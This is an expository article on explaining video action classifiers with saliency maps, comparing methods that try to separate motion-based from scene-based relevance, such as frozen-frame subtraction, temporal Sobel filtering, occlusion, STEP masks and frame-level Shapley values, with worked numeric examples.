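# Separating motion from scene context in saliency explanations of video classifiers

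## Video classifiers, saliency maps and two kinds of evidence

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a short clip and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Most of the research concerns action recognition, where the labels name things people do, such as serving a tennis ball, doing pull-ups or opening a door. A saliency map is a common way to explain a single prediction. It gives each pixel in each frame a score, called relevance, for how important the pixel was to the prediction, and people usually view it as a heat map on top of the video. Researchers first developed these maps for photographs, where a pixel can matter only for what it shows. In a video, a pixel can also matter for how it changes between frames, but the map combines both kinds of importance in one score.

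A classifier that correctly labels a clip of a tennis serve may have used the player's swing, or it may have used the court, which a single photograph would show just as well. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (Hiley, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) presents a saliency map for such a clip, in which the player swings at a ball on a lawn with a building behind. The map was made using a network trained on UCF-101, a collection of videos of 101 actions. It marked the ball and the player's upper body as relevant, but also the lawn and the building, and it gave little reason to rank either pair above the other.

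There is good reason to suspect that video classifiers rely on the setting. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, took a network trained to recognise places, fitted a simple linear classifier to its output, and got 59.7% of UCF-101 actions right, where guessing gets about 1%. This shows that the actions in these videos are easy to predict from the setting, but it doesn't prove that any given action classifier relies on it. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, where they tested models on clips in which a person doing one action appears against the background of another. Slow-Only, a convolutional video classifier, predicted the background's action in 26.24% of clips and the person's in 11.71%. Newer models that combine video with language did better, but with five answers to choose from, the largest one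 tested still picked the background's action slightly more often than the person's (48.39% against 45.73%).

Two classifiers could have the same test accuracy but make different mistakes later, because one relies on appearance and the other on motion. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must recognise "put-down plate". If its classifier depends on the look of the plate, it will fail when a hand covers the plate or someone picks up a flat lid. If it depends on the downward movement, it will fail when the user lowers something else.

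### Static and dynamic information

"Motion" and "appearance" are the everyday words for this contrast, but both are slightly imprecise. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) calls information static if it arises from single frames, and dynamic if it arises only from considering several frames together. Colour and texture are static. Motion is dynamic, but so is a light that flashes without moving, which is why the paper uses the broader term "dynamic". It avoids "appearance" for static information because movement can also reveal how a thing looks. For example, the outline of a camouflaged object may be invisible in every single frame but clear once the object moves.

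Scene context is narrower than static information. It covers the surroundings of an action, such as a court, a building and nearby objects. A player's clothes and posture are also static, but they are not part of the scene.

Real videos don't divide neatly into the two kinds of information, even though the definitions are clear. An object's shape belongs to both, because it is visible in a single frame and anyone who sees the object move also sees its boundary. Kowal and colleagues, who went on to measure how much of each kind trained networks encode, conclude that a complete separation is not feasible. Posture causes a similar overlap. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) found that models can use the pose in one frame to identify people performing an action such as a basketball shot, though several frames work better. A raised arm and a bent back can likewise reveal a tennis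 serve in a single frame. So a classifier that still recognises the serve from a still image may be using the player's posture rather than the court.

### How a classifier combines frames

An ordinary convolutional network slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, across an image and records how strongly each patch matches the kernel's pattern. If the network handles each frame of a video this way and pools the results, it loses the order of the frames. A 3D convolutional network stacks the frames into a block, with time as the third axis, and slides a small cube of weights through it. An edge moving right across successive frames forms a slanted surface in the block, which the cube can match much as a flat kernel matches a diagonal line in an image.

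*Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) introduced C3D, a convenient example because much of the early work on explaining video models used it. Its kernels cover three by three pixels in three successive frames. In the paper's comparison on UCF-101, networks with this kernel size did best, and a network whose kernels covered one frame at a time did clearly worse. C3D takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, which pooling layers between the convolution layers shrink. The first pooling layer keeps the number of time steps unchanged and each later one halves it, so at the last convolution layer the 16 frames have been reduced to two time steps, each a grid of seven by seven cells.

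Most of these kernels have both a spatial and a temporal component, as Hiley, Taylor and colleagues point out, and none is reserved for movement. This is the root of the difficulty with the tennis map, because the two kinds of evidence have already passed through the same weights by the time the network produces a score.

Video transformers combine frames differently, using an operation called attention. TimeSformer, introduced in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021), cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Attention then updates each vector with a weighted sum over other patches, with weights computed by comparing the patches with one another. In the version that worked best, each patch attends first to the same position in the other frames and then to the rest of its own frame.

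Bertasius and colleagues also trained a version without attention across time. On Kinetics-400, a large set of action clips from YouTube, it reached 76.9% accuracy, against 78.0% for the best version. On Something-Something V2, where classes include pushing something from left to right and pushing it from right to left, it reached only 36.6%, against 59.5%. (The best version has more parameters, but a version with attention across time and no extra parameters still reached 58.5%.) *V-JEPA 2 (2025)*, a report on a more recent family of video models, similarly divides benchmarks into tasks about appearance, for which one frame is generally enough even when the labels describe actions, and tasks about motion, which need several.

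Many later transformers start from "tubelets", small blocks of video that, as *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) notes, may span several consecutive frames. Change over those frames is then inside a single vector before any attention takes place. State-space models are a third design. VideoMamba, from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VideoMamba*, processes the patches in sequence, frame after frame, and carries along a hidden state that each new patch updates:

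$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch and $h_{t-1}$ the state left by everything before it. The model makes one pass forwards and one backwards.

Some classifiers receive movement as a separate input in the form of optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two frames. Algorithms compute it largely by tracking brightness. For example, if a bright spot in one frame reappears three pixels to the right in the next, the flow there is three pixels rightward. *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019), a review of explanation methods for video, describes "two-stream" networks that run one network on the frames and another on stacked flow fields, then combine their decisions. Adding flow also improved 3D convolutional networks, even though they already receive the frames from which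 flow is computed. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (Hiley, Preece and colleagues, 2020) interprets this as a sign that the 3D networks of the time were poor at learning motion.

Flow will often stand in for "what moves", but it is an imperfect substitute because when the camera pans across the tennis court, the lawn and the building have flow too.

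### How saliency maps are made

The simplest map is a gradient. For each pixel, it gives how much the class score would change if the pixel's value changed by a tiny amount. A single backward pass, the same procedure used in training, can compute this for all pixels. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) call this sensitivity analysis in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, and stress that it describes how the score varies around the input, not why the score is high.

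Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at each layer during the backward pass, which gives sharper pictures with fine edges. But *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the Guided Backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical.

Their own method, Grad-CAM, works at the last convolution layer instead of at the pixels. That layer produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each grid to get a weight for that pattern, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive part. For video the average also runs over time steps $t$:

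$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t,i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{tij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The method then stretches the result to the size of the input. On C3D that means stretching 98 numbers (two time steps of seven by seven cells) over some 200,000 pixel positions in 16 frames. Hiley, Preece and colleagues saw the consequence in their 2020 experiments: Grad-CAM relevance barely changed over time, which they put down to the stretching. A Grad-CAM map of C3D can't show that one particular frame of the serve mattered. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by the Guided Backpropagation map, which brings back fine detail.

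Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins from a different idea, namely that an explanation should divide up the score. It assigns the whole score to the output neuron as relevance and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron hands its relevance on to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, and a neuron's own relevance is the sum of what it receives. In its simplest form the rule is

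$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}^+$ is the positive contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs, which contributed 2 and 1 to its value. The first gets 4 and the second gets 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues used a variant for the tennis clip that also subtracts something for inputs that lowered a neuron's value.

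Deep Taylor decomposition, from Montavon and colleagues, supplies a justification for rules of this kind. It compares the input $x$ with a "root point" $\tilde{x}$, a similar input for which the score is zero. In their illustration the input is a photograph of a building and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out. The relevance of pixel $p$ is its difference from the root point, times the gradient there:

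$$R_p(x) = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{x=\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

Finding a good root point for a whole deep network takes a lot of computation and is sometimes infeasible, so the method solves a smaller version of the problem at each neuron and chains the results together. Relevance is always measured relative to some input without the evidence, but the rules don't ensure that this input is the same tennis serve with the movement removed. This helps explain why the tennis map is so hard to read.

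### Three questions about motion

Early work on video maps tended to treat relevance that follows a moving thing as proof that the network uses movement. One example is *Saliency Tubes* (2019), which weights the activations of a 3D network's last convolution layer by their importance to the chosen class, drops the weak ones and stretches the rest to the size of the video. In a Tai Chi clip, the resulting tube was strong during a backstep and a movement of the left hand, and weak during the front step between them. In a clip of someone opening a door, it was strong on the moving hand and then on the moving door, and it stayed strong where the door had been after the door left the picture. In a clip of someone stirring, a network that handles frames separately had highlights in every frame, while the 3D network had them only around the stirring. The paper concludes that movement strongly influences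 3D networks.

That may well be true, but the maps don't establish it. The two networks in the stirring comparison differed in architecture and pre-training data, as well as in the use of 3D kernels. One would also expect a network that responds to the look of a spoon in a pot to produce highlights in only a few frames, if the spoon is there only in those frames.

Part of the confusion is that "motion was relevant" can answer any of three questions.

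One question is whether the relevant region moves. A saliency map and an optical flow field are enough to answer it, but they don't show why the region matters to the classifier. A tennis player's white shirt moves throughout the serve, and the map will assign relevance to it even if the classifier has merely learned to associate white shirts with tennis.

Another question is whether the score would change if someone removed the movement but kept the look of each frame. This is the relevance of motion itself, and it can't be determined from the original map because it depends on how the network would respond to a different input. The usual test uses a frozen clip, in which one frame repeats in place of others so that nothing moves.

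The last question is whether the model encodes change between frames at all. Researchers commonly test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as speed, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the prediction depends on it. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) attached a language model to V-JEPA, a video encoder trained to predict hidden parts of videos, and trained the combination on captions and questions in the usual way. On 540 questions about playback speed, each with three possible answers, a probe on the encoder's activations got 86.7% right. The full model got 33.7%, about chance, and in 89% of cases its answer stayed the same when the clip's timing changed. After training that included questions answerable only from the change between frames, the model reached 92.8% with the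 same encoder. This system answers questions rather than classifying actions, but the same thing could happen in any network whose later layers don't have to use what the earlier ones compute.

### No correct map, and three views of what to do

It is hard to choose among saliency methods because nobody can draw the correct map for a clip to compare them against. A person can outline the racket and the ball but doesn't know which pixels the network used, which is what the map is meant to show. Hiley, Preece and colleagues write that "there is no ground truth" for their own maps.

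Formal requirements also leave more than one possible saliency map. Montavon and colleagues ask that relevance add up to the score and never be negative, but they describe two absurd maps that meet both requirements. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel. In their 2019 review, Hiley and colleagues relay the objection that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every possible input, because its rules depend on how each network is built. Researchers therefore check faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model used, indirectly. For example, deletion and insertion tests remove or restore pixels in order of relevance and track the model's confidence.

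That review identified only two video-specific methods for explaining single predictions: Saliency Tubes, and the attempt by Hiley, Taylor and colleagues to split the tennis saliency map in two. Three views of the problem have since emerged.

The Cardiff group around Hiley holds that an ordinary saliency map already contains the motion part, which can be extracted by subtracting or filtering out the rest. Vasu and colleagues think a single map mixes motion with the rest so thoroughly that they can't be separated, so they alter the video in two separate ways, blurring regions to find where the model's evidence lies and replacing frames to find when it occurs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, use the example of a baseball swing, where heat maps don't distinguish a twisting torso from a jersey or a baseball field. They abandon heat maps and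 build a classifier that must make its prediction from separate sets of motion, object and scene concepts.

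## Extracting the motion part from an ordinary saliency map

The Cardiff group's approach needs only a trained video classifier and a program that makes saliency maps, with no retraining or list of concepts. An ordinary map should contain the motion part because methods such as deep Taylor decomposition divide up the class score across the map. If movement raised the score for a tennis serve, the extra relevance must be somewhere in the map. The group has published two ways to find it. One subtracts maps of still frames, and the other filters the map for relevance that changes over time.

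### Subtracting maps of still frames

Hiley and colleagues called their 2019 method discriminative relevance. It starts with an ordinary deep Taylor map of the clip for one class, say pull-ups. The user then takes each frame in turn, repeats it until it fills a whole clip, and makes a new map for the same class. With this frozen clip the network has only the contents of that one frame to work with, so the new map should show the frame's static relevance. Subtracting it from the original should leave the part due to motion:

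$$R^{\text{motion}}_t = R_t - R^{\text{frozen}}_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the original map at frame $t$, and $R^{\text{frozen}}_t$ is the map of that frame when the whole clip consists of copies of it. C3D, the network used in the experiments, can't process a single frame, so the other 15 places in the clip must be filled. Black frames would add a sudden change from picture to darkness, which is itself temporal information. Repeating the frame avoids this.

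Discriminative relevance resembles an earlier technique, contrastive explanation, which subtracts a map for all the other classes from a map for the chosen class to remove relevance that would support any class. The result of discriminative relevance is harder to interpret because its two maps come from different inputs rather than the same one.

Suppose a frame has only two pixels, one on the arm of a man doing pull-ups and one on the wall behind him, and the frame's share of the class score is 10. The original map gives 6 to the arm and 4 to the wall. Freezing the frame lowers its share only slightly, to 9, but the arm's movement no longer contributes, so the frozen frame's map gives 3 to the arm and 6 to the wall. Subtracting this map from the original leaves +3 for the arm and −2 for the wall.

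The wall's value is negative only because the wall received more relevance in the frozen clip than in the original. It didn't count against pull-ups in either map. Some negative values are unavoidable here because the motion values must add up to the difference between the two shares of the score, which is 1. If the arm gets +3, the other values must add up to −2.

Now suppose freezing the frame cuts its share to 4.5, divided in the same proportions into 1.5 for the arm and 3 for the wall. The arm's motion value becomes +4.5 and the wall's becomes +1. The wall now appears to matter because of motion, although it never moved. So the sign of a background pixel's motion value depends partly on how far the total score falls.

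Hiley and colleagues applied the method to a C3D network with 75% validation accuracy on UCF-101 and presented two clips. In one, the tennis serve, subtraction brought out the ball and the player's upper body, where the swing begins. The ordinary map had hardly distinguished these from the lawn and the building. This result best supports the method because the highlighted regions are the ones a person would expect.

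The other clip shows a man doing pull-ups. The ordinary map marked most of the scene as relevant, especially edges, and the maps of the frozen frames emphasised edges even more. After subtraction, positive relevance remained on the man's head and the core of his body, while the background, the metal frame and the video's watermark turned negative. Most of the positive relevance fell at the highest and lowest points of the exercise. Hiley and colleagues suggest that the sharp change of direction at those points may explain this.

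That is plausible, but these were apparently also the first and last frames of the clip, and relevance methods can favour such frames for other reasons. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) describes 2018 work by Anders and others that addressed systematic imbalances in deep Taylor maps of video, which that work termed "border" and "lookahead" effects. *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used relevance propagation on convolutional classifiers and found that frames at the beginning and end of a video contributed more than the rest across Kinetics-400. Few of those videos can have started and ended at a turning point in the action. Subtraction would cancel such an effect if the frozen clips showed it equally strongly, but two examples can't establish that they do.

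Hiley and colleagues call the method an approximation for two reasons. First, the spatial and temporal relevance don't add up to the original relevance, so they aren't true fractions of it. A plain difference always adds back to the original if the signs are kept, as 6 and −2 add up to the wall's 4, so the mismatch presumably concerns amounts without their signs, or maps that have been rescaled. Second, the frozen frames received more relevance for pull-ups than the same frames did in the original clip, so the static part can't be a share of the original relevance. This happened even though the network classified the frozen frames as other actions.

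Computing time grows with the length of the clip because every frame needs its own map. For C3D's 16 frames, an explanation requires 17 maps. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, measured 0.021 seconds for a Grad-CAM map of R3D, another 3D convolutional network. At that speed, 17 maps would take only about 0.36 seconds. Deep Taylor maps take longer because the method propagates relevance all the way back to the pixels, but the full set could take many times longer than this and still be faster than STEP, which searches for the most important region by repeated optimisation and took 18.7 seconds in the same comparison.

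### Filtering the map for change

According to Gaya-Morey and colleagues, the Cardiff group later identified weaknesses in subtraction and proposed a filter instead. Hiley, Preece and colleagues published this method in 2020 as selective relevance. It uses only the original map, so the network needs no extra passes to process a frozen clip, and there is no second map that might explain a different decision from the first.

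The filter relies on a Sobel kernel, a small set of weights that image-processing programs have long used to find edges. Along the time axis, its core operation is to take a pixel's relevance in the next frame and subtract its relevance in the previous one. (A full Sobel kernel also averages over neighbouring pixels to reduce noise.) The result is large where relevance is changing quickly and close to zero where it is steady. The method then keeps the original relevance wherever the change exceeds a threshold:

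$$D = S_t * R, \qquad R^{\text{motion}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } D > k\sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R$ is the original map, $S_t$ is the kernel along time, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and $k$ is a number that the user chooses. Relevance that fails the test counts as spatial. Each pixel in each frame goes entirely to one part or the other, so the two parts always add up to the original map. Subtraction could split 6 units of relevance on the man's arm into 3 static and 3 motion, whereas the filter has to assign all 6 to the same part.

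Differentiating the saliency map instead of the video gives a result that depends on the classifier. The derivative of the video would be the same for every classifier, and it would mark anything that changes in brightness, including a spectator walking past behind the tennis court. If the spectator has no relevance in any frame, her relevance doesn't change, so she doesn't appear in the derivative of the map.

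*Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from the DAIS ITA defence research programme behind much of this work, shows an explosion that a 3D convolutional network detected. Almost everything in a debris cloud moves, but the filter marked only the origin of the blast and parts of the cloud's leading edge as temporally relevant, and other parts of the debris as spatially relevant. So the filter does more than detect movement, though the picture can't show whether the network used the movement of the leading edge.

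The filter assumes that, at a fixed position, relevance due to motion changes over time while relevance due to appearance stays constant. Either part of this assumption can fail. The tennis player's white shirt could make relevance rise and fall at the pixels it crosses because of its colour alone, which affects how to interpret the group's evaluation on 1,010 videos. Water running steadily from a tap may keep the same pixels equally relevant throughout a clip, so the filter would count that relevance as spatial even if the network had relied on the water's flow.

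### One pixel over eight frames

The table shows a single pixel as a tennis racket passes over it. The change in each frame is the relevance in the next frame minus the relevance in the previous one. The first frame has no previous frame and the last has no next one, so each uses its own relevance in place of the missing value. The standard deviation in this example is 2 and the threshold is two standard deviations, so the change has to exceed 4.

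| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Change | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 | −6 | −7 | −2 |
| Kept, rises only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept, rises and falls | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

As intended, the filter would remove all the relevance of a lawn pixel that scored 7 in every frame, for a total of 56, but it keeps some of the racket pixel's relevance, which totals only 31.

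The row for rises applies the formula literally. A change of −7 is as fast as a change of +7, but it isn't above 4, so the filter removes the relevance there. As a result, it keeps the racket's arrival and drops its departure. Which direction the filter keeps depends on a convention. Convolution in the strict mathematical sense reverses the kernel, which would keep the falls and drop the rises, while the operation that neural-network software calls convolution doesn't reverse it. There is no obvious reason to treat one direction as motion and the other as appearance. Using the absolute value of the change would treat them alike, and here it would increase the relevance kept from 8 to 19.

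In frame 5, the filter removes the pixel in both versions even though its relevance is highest there, because a quantity at its peak is hardly changing. The filtered map may therefore be empty at the moment that mattered most to the prediction, with highlights just before it and perhaps just after. This could easily mislead a viewer who uses the map to judge when the evidence for the prediction appeared.

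The threshold matters just as much. If only rises count, a threshold of half a standard deviation would keep 55% of this pixel's relevance, two would keep 26% and three would keep 19%. The share of a prediction attributed to motion therefore depends on $k$. The percentage has little meaning by itself, though one can still use it to compare two networks at the same setting.

A threshold in standard deviations also adapts to the map's scale. Dividing every value in a map by ten divides the standard deviation by ten too, so the same pixels pass. This is convenient when maps from different methods have different scales. But a map whose relevance barely changes over time can produce a motion map that looks as definite as one from a map with large changes, unless the display keeps the original scale.

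The survey *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis* compares filtered maps with their originals and describes the filtered deep Taylor explanations as simpler and more focused. Part of that improvement is guaranteed whatever the network has learned, because by Chebyshev's inequality at most one position in nine can lie $3\sigma$ or more from the average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the changes. A sparser map may well be easier to read, but its sparseness is not evidence that the filter has found the right pixels.

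### Maps with too few time steps

The filter can only find changes that the original map records, which is a serious problem for Grad-CAM. On C3D, Grad-CAM's maps have two time steps for 16 frames. Linear interpolation is a standard way to stretch them to the full clip. If a region's relevance is 2 in the first step and 10 in the second, the stretched map keeps it at 2 for the first few frames, raises it by about 1 per frame through the middle of the clip and keeps it at 10 until the end. The filter responds to this rise, even though the interpolation created it. The filter can detect only that the region mattered more in the second half of the clip than in the first. If a swing starts and finishes within one half, the map doesn't show when in that half it happened.

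For some networks, selective relevance would keep nothing from a Grad-CAM map. Uchiyama and colleagues report that their Grad-CAM maps for R3D and R(2+1)D came from a four-by-four grid with a single time step. Stretching this grid across the video gives every frame the same relevance, so the change over time is zero everywhere. Someone who didn't know about the grid might conclude that the network ignored motion.

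Deep Taylor maps and Guided Backpropagation avoid this limit because they assign a separate value to each pixel in each frame. Guided Grad-CAM partly avoids it, but nearly all the change over time that the filter finds will come from its Guided Backpropagation part. This is a drawback because that part may differ little between classes.

### Cost and later use

Where the map is fine enough, the filter's clearest advantage is how little computation it needs. The basic operation along time is one subtraction per pixel in each frame, which is negligible next to the pass through the network that produced the map. DAIS ITA describes the method as running in real time on an edge processor, a small computer close to the camera. Vasu and colleagues' method needs 500 optimisation steps to fit its two masks to a clip, which takes 11.7 seconds on a convolutional classifier, or roughly 2 seconds per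 clip in batches of eight. Of these methods, only the filter could keep up with a live feed.

The group and its partners extended both methods to sound. *VADR* (Taylor, Hiley and colleagues, 2020) separated temporal from non-temporal information in networks that combine video with audio. The accompanying code, DAIS ITA's *Visual & Acoustic Discriminative Relevance for Activity Recognition*, joins C3D to the audio network VGGish and uses only the UCF-101 classes that have soundtracks. *Explainable Multimodal Activity Recognition for Interpretable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Hiley, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) then extended the filter to sound, so that an operator could see which fast-changing sights and sounds were relevant to a detection.

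DAIS ITA reports tests of selective relevance on the convolutional networks C3D, MARS, MERS and SlowFast. MARS and MERS are interesting choices because they receive only ordinary frames but are trained to imitate a network that receives optical flow. The programme rates the work at technology readiness level 3 to 4, which on the usual nine-point scale is between proof of concept and laboratory validation.

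Fan and colleagues used relevance propagation in another way to get information about time. Their classifiers make a prediction for each frame and average the results. They explained each frame's prediction separately, measured how much of the relevance went to other frames, and then found the length of the shortest run of frames around that frame containing 97.5% of the relevance. For I3D, a 3D convolutional network with 16 input frames, the run averaged 6.6 frames on Kinetics-400 and 8.2 on Something-Something V2. Given the two datasets, one would expect the run to be longer on Something-Something V2.

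But the run length did not correlate strongly with accuracy, and it was similar for actions that people consider temporal and actions they consider static. A neighbouring frame may be relevant only because an object is easier to see there. The measure therefore shows how widely a network gathers evidence over time, but not whether that evidence is motion.

No published work appears to test discriminative or selective relevance on a video transformer. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude transformers. Uchiyama and colleagues write approvingly of separating Grad-CAM into spatial and temporal information, but they leave the technique out of their comparisons, even though these cover TimeSformer. Gaya-Morey and colleagues list both Cardiff methods in their survey but test neither, understandably, since the six methods they adapt all work by removing parts of the input. Vasu and colleagues also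 use TimeSformer but include neither method in their baselines.

The filter can in principle be applied to transformers, since it needs only a map with separate values for each frame. But if a model's tubelets span two frames, a tubelet-level map has half as many time steps as the video has frames, which is a milder form of the problem with Grad-CAM.

*STAA* (2024) explains a transformer by aggregating its attention weights into one score per frame and a separate map of regions within each frame. This separates timing from location, but it doesn't separate motion from appearance, since an object visible in a frame can give that frame a high score.

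The filter could also be applied to newer maps. *READ* (2026) produces a map from VideoMamba for every frame of a clip, with positive and negative relevance. Its examples show two complications for a filter along time. In both clips of someone playing the violin, relevance was highest in the first frame, so the filter would register a drop near the start that may have nothing to do with the movement of the bow. The filter also can't distinguish fading evidence against the class from new evidence for it, because it registers a rise of 6 whether a pixel's relevance goes from −6 to 0 or from 0 to 6.

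## Testing where and when separately by altering the video

The rules for passing relevance back through a network are partly a matter of choice. A more direct way to learn whether a classifier used something is to remove it and see whether the prediction changes. If a classifier still recognises a tennis serve with the court blurred, it didn't need the court. This test suits convolutional networks and transformers equally well because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

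It also explains why one saliency map isn't enough. Blurring a racket hides its shape in every frame, along with much of its visible movement. Repeating one frame stops the movement but leaves the racket in plain view. A method that makes only one of these changes can't measure the effect of the other. This is Vasu and colleagues' main argument for two separate tests, and the older removal methods show why they thought both were necessary.

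### Hiding parts of the picture

Gaya-Morey and colleagues break removal methods down into seven choices: how to divide the video into regions, how many regions to hide at once, what to replace them with, how many altered videos to try, which output to track, how to turn the results into scores and how to display the scores. For example, their video version of LIME divides a clip into about 200 superpixels, which are groups of nearby pixels with similar colours that can extend over several frames. It blurs a random half of them, records the class score and repeats this 1,000 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which superpixels were visible, and uses each superpixel's coefficient as its relevance.

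The choice of regions limits what the map can show. A fixed block of video might cover the tennis player's arm in one frame and the court behind it in the next, so Uchiyama and colleagues make the hidden patch follow the object. They place a regular grid of 196 points on the first frame (112 by 112 pixels), centre a 16-by-16 patch on each point, and track the points through the clip with optical flow. Points on the same object should move alike, so the method merges each patch with the three others that move most like it. It then hides the merged region throughout the clip and measures the effect on the score. In a clip of cliff diving, the map highlights the diver and changes smoothly over time.

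The method uses optical flow only to decide where the patch goes, so the resulting map does not isolate motion. Hiding the diver removes the body's shape, colours and finer movements together, so the score could fall just as far for a classifier that recognises swimwear as for one that recognises diving. The test may also understate the role of motion, because a patch that follows the diver traces the path of the dive, and a classifier that relies on this path could still pick it up from the patch.

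Following the flow also loses information about time, as Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out, because a region that runs through the whole clip gets the same relevance in every frame. It also works poorly when someone walks into view halfway through, because the regions come from the first frame. Uchiyama and colleagues also offer a version that is about 2.4 times as fast, which estimates every change in the score from a single gradient. This version loses the main advantage of removal, because the classifier never receives a clip with the region missing.

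STEP approaches the problem from the other side and searches for a small part of the video that is enough for the prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, introduced it as an extension of a method for photographs. It learns a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every frame, and mixes the clip $x$ with a blurred copy $\tilde{x}$:

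$$x' = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{x}$$

The video stays sharp where the mask is 1 and is blurred where it is 0. The user chooses how much of the video to keep sharp, say 10%. STEP sorts the mask values from highest to lowest and penalises any departure from a list in which the top 10% are ones and the rest are zeros. It adjusts the mask to make the class score as high as possible, subject to this penalty.

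Because a video has so many pixels, such a search can find scattered fragments that raise the score but don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. STEP discourages this by sliding a small ellipsoid (11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and 7 frames long in the original version) through the mask and favouring masks whose high values fill it. As a result, the kept regions tend to form tubes that change shape gradually.

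Without smoothing over time, the masks for R(2+1)D, a 3D convolutional network, tended to emphasise the first and last frames of a clip. Li and colleagues joined clips of kitchen actions to neighbouring footage without the action, and checked whether the frame with the highest relevance fell within the action. It did in 34% of cases without smoothing and in 47% with it. Smoothing assumes that evidence lasts for several frames, which may not hold for something as brief as a racket hitting a ball.

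*Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which extends their earlier study, found that a classifier could remain confident when only 5% of a clip stayed sharp. In some UCF-101 clips, the most useful region was a background object, such as a basketball backboard, rather than the player. A backboard doesn't move, so its relevance can hardly come from its own movement. If STEP had kept the player sharp instead, we couldn't have drawn a similar conclusion, because the player's appearance and movement would both have remained in the sharp region. The score would show only that the two together were enough.

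An earlier method, a 2024 variant of LIME by Gaya-Morey and others, tests space and time separately. It hides parts of the picture in one set of trials and parts of the timeline in another, then merges the two explanations. This takes less time than testing every combination, but the results get worse the more a clip varies over time.

### Scores for whole frames

If the question is when the evidence occurs, one can also ignore pixels and score whole frames. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, did this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. Here the frames are the team and the class score is the reward. A frame's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when it joins a set $S$ of other frames:

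$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames and $f(S)$ is the score for the frames in $S$, kept in their original order. The fraction weights the sets as though the frames arrived one at a time, with every order of arrival equally likely. The values add up to the score for all the frames minus the score for no frames, and two frames that always add the same amount to the score get the same value. Price and Damen call frames with positive values supporting and the rest distracting. For one classifier of eight-frame clips, four frames per clip lowered the score for the correct class on average.

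Suppose a clip of someone closing a cupboard has three frames. Frame A shows the door open, frame B shows a hand pushing it and frame C shows it shut. The table gives the scores of two imaginary classifiers for every set of frames. One scores each frame separately and adds the scores, while the other compares the open door with the shut one.

| Frames available | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
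|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding classifier | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Comparing classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

For the adding classifier, the Shapley values are 4, 1 and 4. For the comparing classifier, frame A adds nothing if it arrives first, or second after B. It adds 6 if it arrives second after C, and 9 if it arrives last. Over the six possible orders, A's contributions are 0, 0, 0, 6, 9 and 9, which average 4. The same calculation gives 1 for B and 4 for C.

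The two classifiers therefore get identical explanations, although one uses only static information and the other must compare frames. In the table, frame A by itself scores 4 in one row and 0 in the other, but averaging removes this difference. As with STAA, a high frame score doesn't show that the frame's relation to other frames mattered.

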